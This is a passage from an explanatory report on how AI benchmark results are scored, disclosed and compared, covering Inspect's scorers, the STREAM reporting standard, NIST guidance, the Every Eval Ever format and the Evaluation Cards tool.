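| Average | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one of two tries succeeds | 0.7 |
| Best result | 1 |

The 0.1 and 0.7 come from counting pairs. Five tries make ten pairs, of which one contains two successes and three contain none.

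By default, Inspect uses the first metric of the first score as the headline number, so the order of scores or metrics in the code can determine which figure people see. An author can instead name the headline metric when defining the task, and Inspect records that choice in the log.

### Scorer fixes with no before-and-after scores

Several changes to Inspect's scorers could have altered results. Safety CLI's *Inspect-ai*, a copy of the release notes, records that version 0.3.21 added an at-least-one-of-k score and that the next version fixed an issue affecting that score's results. The same notes show that version 0.3.27 corrected rounding in two scorers and text comparison in one of them. Tidyverse's release notes for a related R package describe a scorer that inflated partial-credit scores when no answer earned the top grade.

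A safety benchmark had a problem with its judge. Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT* documents a test of whether jailbreaks produce useful harmful answers. A judge decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and convincing the answer is, each on a five-point scale:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refusal})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

In February 2026, the maintainers fixed how the program selects a judge when the user doesn't name one. A different judge could change the score even though the formula stayed the same.

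These notes don't include scores from before and after the fixes, so they can't show how much the results changed. METR's move to Inspect can't show this either, because METR changed its tasks in the same release, and any difference between its old and new time horizons reflects both changes.

Users of shared code still have to check it. A proposal on the funding site Manifund for Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests, describes feedback from eight staff at UK and US government institutes. It reports that users run their own checks because they don't fully trust the implementations, and that some tests fail silently. The applicants had a reason to stress these problems, since they wanted money to fix them, but the complaint is plausible. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, add that poor documentation of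 the original tests makes their results hard to reproduce.

### What STREAM requires companies to disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It applies to the reports that companies publish with new models. A company earns full, half or no credit on each of 28 criteria, which cover most of the choices behind a reported number:

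- **Cases:** the number of test items and, if the company used only part of a test, the size of the whole and how it chose the part.
- **Success rule:** the answer format, any scoring details that readers wouldn't expect, and any departure from the test designer's method.
- **Judge:** who or what graded open-ended answers, how the grading worked, and whether the company checked it against other graders.
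- **Summary:** the statistic, such as a mean or maximum, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs.
- **Comparison:** human scores where available, and any differences between the test that people took and the one the model took.

STREAM requires some of these details only for full credit. It doesn't prescribe the metric itself, and a badly flawed test can earn full credit if the report describes it well enough. It also calls for only the overall agreement between an automated judge and other graders, which is not enough to correct a success rate for the judge's mistakes.

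In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM, which they helped write, to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. All three reports came out before STREAM, so these figures are a baseline and not a measure of adoption.

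A test's answer format can affect whether a new model appears better than its predecessor. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, where the models had to pick one correct option. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends asking for every correct option. When it tested the models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The format may not explain the whole difference between the two sets of results, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

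### NIST's guidance on benchmarks and statistics

NIST has published two documents on benchmark testing in general. The first, AI 800-2, is a draft of preliminary practices for testing language models and agents, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST took comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, and following the practices is voluntary.

The second, AI 800-3, is by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. It recommends analyzing results with an explicit statistical model. In a simple model of this kind, the chance $p$ of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability $a$ and the question's difficulty $d$:

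$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a-d$$

An evaluator who uses a statistical model has to choose whether to measure accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on similar questions in general. The analysis also estimates how hard each question is and how much each source of variation contributes to the scores. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports NIST's complaint that common evaluations leave their assumptions implicit and conflate different measures of performance. Stating the statistical model addresses both problems, but it doesn't show whether the judge applied a sensible success rule.

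### A common format for results

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common file format for evaluation results and a public collection of results in that format. By May 2026, the collection held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models.

Each record can describe the model, the settings, the results and who ran the test. For each metric, it gives the possible range, the type of value and whether a lower score is better. Error bars and individual answers are optional. Batzner and colleagues required few fields because a stricter format would have excluded many existing results.

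Their example of perplexity shows why the metric's name and range are not enough. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}$$

Here $L$ is the model's total loss on the text and $N$ is the text's length, which some programs measure in tokens and others in words. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, while an older model, OPT-6.7B, has 10.86 and 12.29. Llama 2's perplexity is about half of OPT's per token but 72% of it per word. The gap is smaller per word because Llama 2 splits the same text into more tokens, which lowers its loss per token.

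The collection's own statistics depend on how its records are weighted. The share of records that don't name the service that ran the model is 98% if every record has equal weight, but 73% if each of the 31 source formats has equal weight.

### How Evaluation Cards compares reported scores

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public tool that looks for gaps and disagreements in these records. The version they describe covers about 102,000 results. It works in five steps:

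1. It splits each record into single results, one for each combination of model, benchmark and metric.
2. It matches different names for the same model, benchmark or metric.
3. It adds a description of the benchmark from a separate collection.
4. It checks for missing details and for disagreement between reports.
5. It displays the findings in plain language for policy readers, or in more detail for researchers.

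To find disagreements, the tool compares scores for the same model, benchmark and metric. It flags them if

$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{lowest score}}{\text{metric's maximum}-\text{metric's minimum}} > 0.05$$

For accuracy, this means a gap of more than 5 percentage points, and for Artificial Analysis's net score, which runs from −100 to 100, a gap of more than 10 points. The tool applies the test both to one party's different setups and to scores from different parties.

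Reuel and colleagues report two rates of disagreement between parties. Among model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party, 7.2% exceeded the disagreement threshold. Among groups in which more than one organization reported the same metric, 51.9% (94 of 181) did. The rates may differ partly because the paper's formula treats all independent evaluators as one party and averages their scores, which would hide disagreements among them. Neither rate describes published results in general, because 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs studied had results from only one party.

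A gap above the threshold can also arise by chance. If a model can answer half of all questions of a given kind, and two teams each test that same model on their own random sample of 100 of them, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about 44% of the time.

The test can also miss a gap that changes a model's rank. Falcon-40B's MMLU scores from two programs differed by only 3.1 points, but the model ranked third with one program and first with the other. For a metric with no maximum, such as perplexity, the threshold is undefined unless someone picks an arbitrary upper limit. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they use one threshold for every metric and ignore sampling noise.

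Name matching introduces further errors, which can create false disagreements or hide real ones. In samples of 200 names each, the program correctly matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks.

### How many results lack enough detail

Evaluation Cards flags a result as hard to reproduce if the record omits the model's temperature or output length limit. Records of agent tests need three more details, including the testing program. By this standard, 48,698 of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric (96.5%) were incomplete. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers gave neither the temperature nor the output limit for any of these pairs, while the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of these settings.

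Benchmark documentation was also sparse. The median completeness score was 10.7%, equivalent to three of the 28 fields the tool checks.

Some of the missing details may exist elsewhere. For example, the record of GPT-4o's results on Stanford's HELM lists the HELM version as unknown, although Stanford has published raw prompts and outputs for HELM tests. The 96.5% is therefore a better measure of how much a program can find in these records than of how much evaluators have disclosed. Temperature and output length also describe only how the model ran, so a record with both can still leave the judge and the denominator unclear.

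### Using stored answers to explain a mismatch

When evaluators save individual answers, researchers can often find out why two scores differ. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each answer's score with the official score.

On one benchmark, the two runs used the same recipe but had no examples in common, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows from which the recipe picked examples. On a second, the official answers from the Pythia model were blank and scored zero, while the new answers contained text and scored slightly higher. On a third, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with randomness in the models' answers. The average scores alone would not have revealed these causes.

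Stored answers also let researchers try a different judge, denominator or average without running the model again, but only if the records keep the distinctions the new calculation needs. For example, calculating OpenAI's three hallucination rates requires knowing which questions the model declined. Inspect can label these separately from wrong answers, but its default average over repeated tries turns both into zero, so an analyst would need the scores from the individual tries.

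### Adoption and reliability

All these remedies are voluntary. Inspect has the clearest evidence of use, since METR runs its evaluations on it and government staff use the ready-made tests. Every Eval Ever is large, but volunteers converted many of its records from existing leaderboards and papers. Its size shows that the format can hold other people's results, but doesn't show that evaluators have started reporting in it. Evaluation Cards is a working tool, but it draws on those same records. STREAM and NIST's guidance still lack evidence of adoption.

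There is much less evidence that any of this has made comparisons more reliable. In a direct test, several teams would evaluate the same model with and without a standard, to see whether their scores agreed more closely with it. No such result supports Inspect, STREAM, Every Eval Ever, Evaluation Cards or NIST's guidance. The HELM reruns show that detailed records can explain a mismatch, but not that they can prevent one. Reuel and colleagues' interviewees liked Evaluation Cards, and one said it saved a lot of time, but a systematic usability study is still to come. OLMES has somewhat better support, because its developers tested small changes in wording and found that they had little effect on its scores.

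### When a standard spreads a poor definition

Standards can make a poor definition harder to replace. SAEBench's disputed formula for explained variance reached many users because they all used its code, and changing the formula would mean their new results could not be compared with their earlier ones.

Version numbers partly solve this problem. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* describes a scheme that gives each test a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change to the scoring, data or prompts could affect results, while the letter tracks changes in how users run the test.

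Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. Version 4 raised the time limit per task to six minutes. If someone tests GPT-4o on version 3 and GPT-5 on version 4, GPT-5 may score higher partly because it had more time. The guide suggests rerunning the old model on the new version or testing the new model on the old one. Both can be expensive, and using the old version keeps any flaws the update was meant to fix.

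Two users running the same version of an evaluation task can still treat crashes differently, combine repeated tries differently or run different releases of Inspect. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* states that results with the same version number are comparable, but the number doesn't cover these settings, so readers need to check them too.

PyRIT, Microsoft's tool for testing AI systems for security and safety problems, gives each scorer an identifier computed from the scorer's complete configuration, including its prompts and the model it uses (Microsoft, *Scorer Metrics*). Changing the judge model therefore produces a new identifier, even if the metric keeps its name.

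### When one definition is not enough

No single definition suits every purpose. NIST's (2026) announcement of a framework for testing AI applications notes that evaluation methods vary significantly between fields. McCaslin and colleagues expect both the mean and the maximum score to be useful in most tests of dangerous capabilities. The mean describes typical behavior, and the maximum matters because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm.

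Reporting results under several definitions side by side often takes little extra work. Inspect, for example, can calculate several scores from the same set of attempts. But a company can then quote whichever figure looks best. Naming the headline metric before the test makes this harder, provided the company also reports any earlier runs in which it named a different one.

### When disclosure is not enough

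Reed and colleagues reported human experts' scores alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro's for context. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. The caption discloses this difference, but the scores still come from tasks of different difficulty.

Rescoring can't repair that comparison because Gemini didn't answer the harder version, so someone would have to run the model again. Rescoring can help when two studies differ only in their judge, denominator or averaging method, but only if both sets of model answers were saved.

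Companies may not want to publish answers from biological tests because some contain dangerous information and because published questions can end up in the training data of later models. STREAM lets a company withhold sensitive details if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, which then provides a statement for the report. That party could rescore the answers if it received them, but STREAM doesn't require it to.
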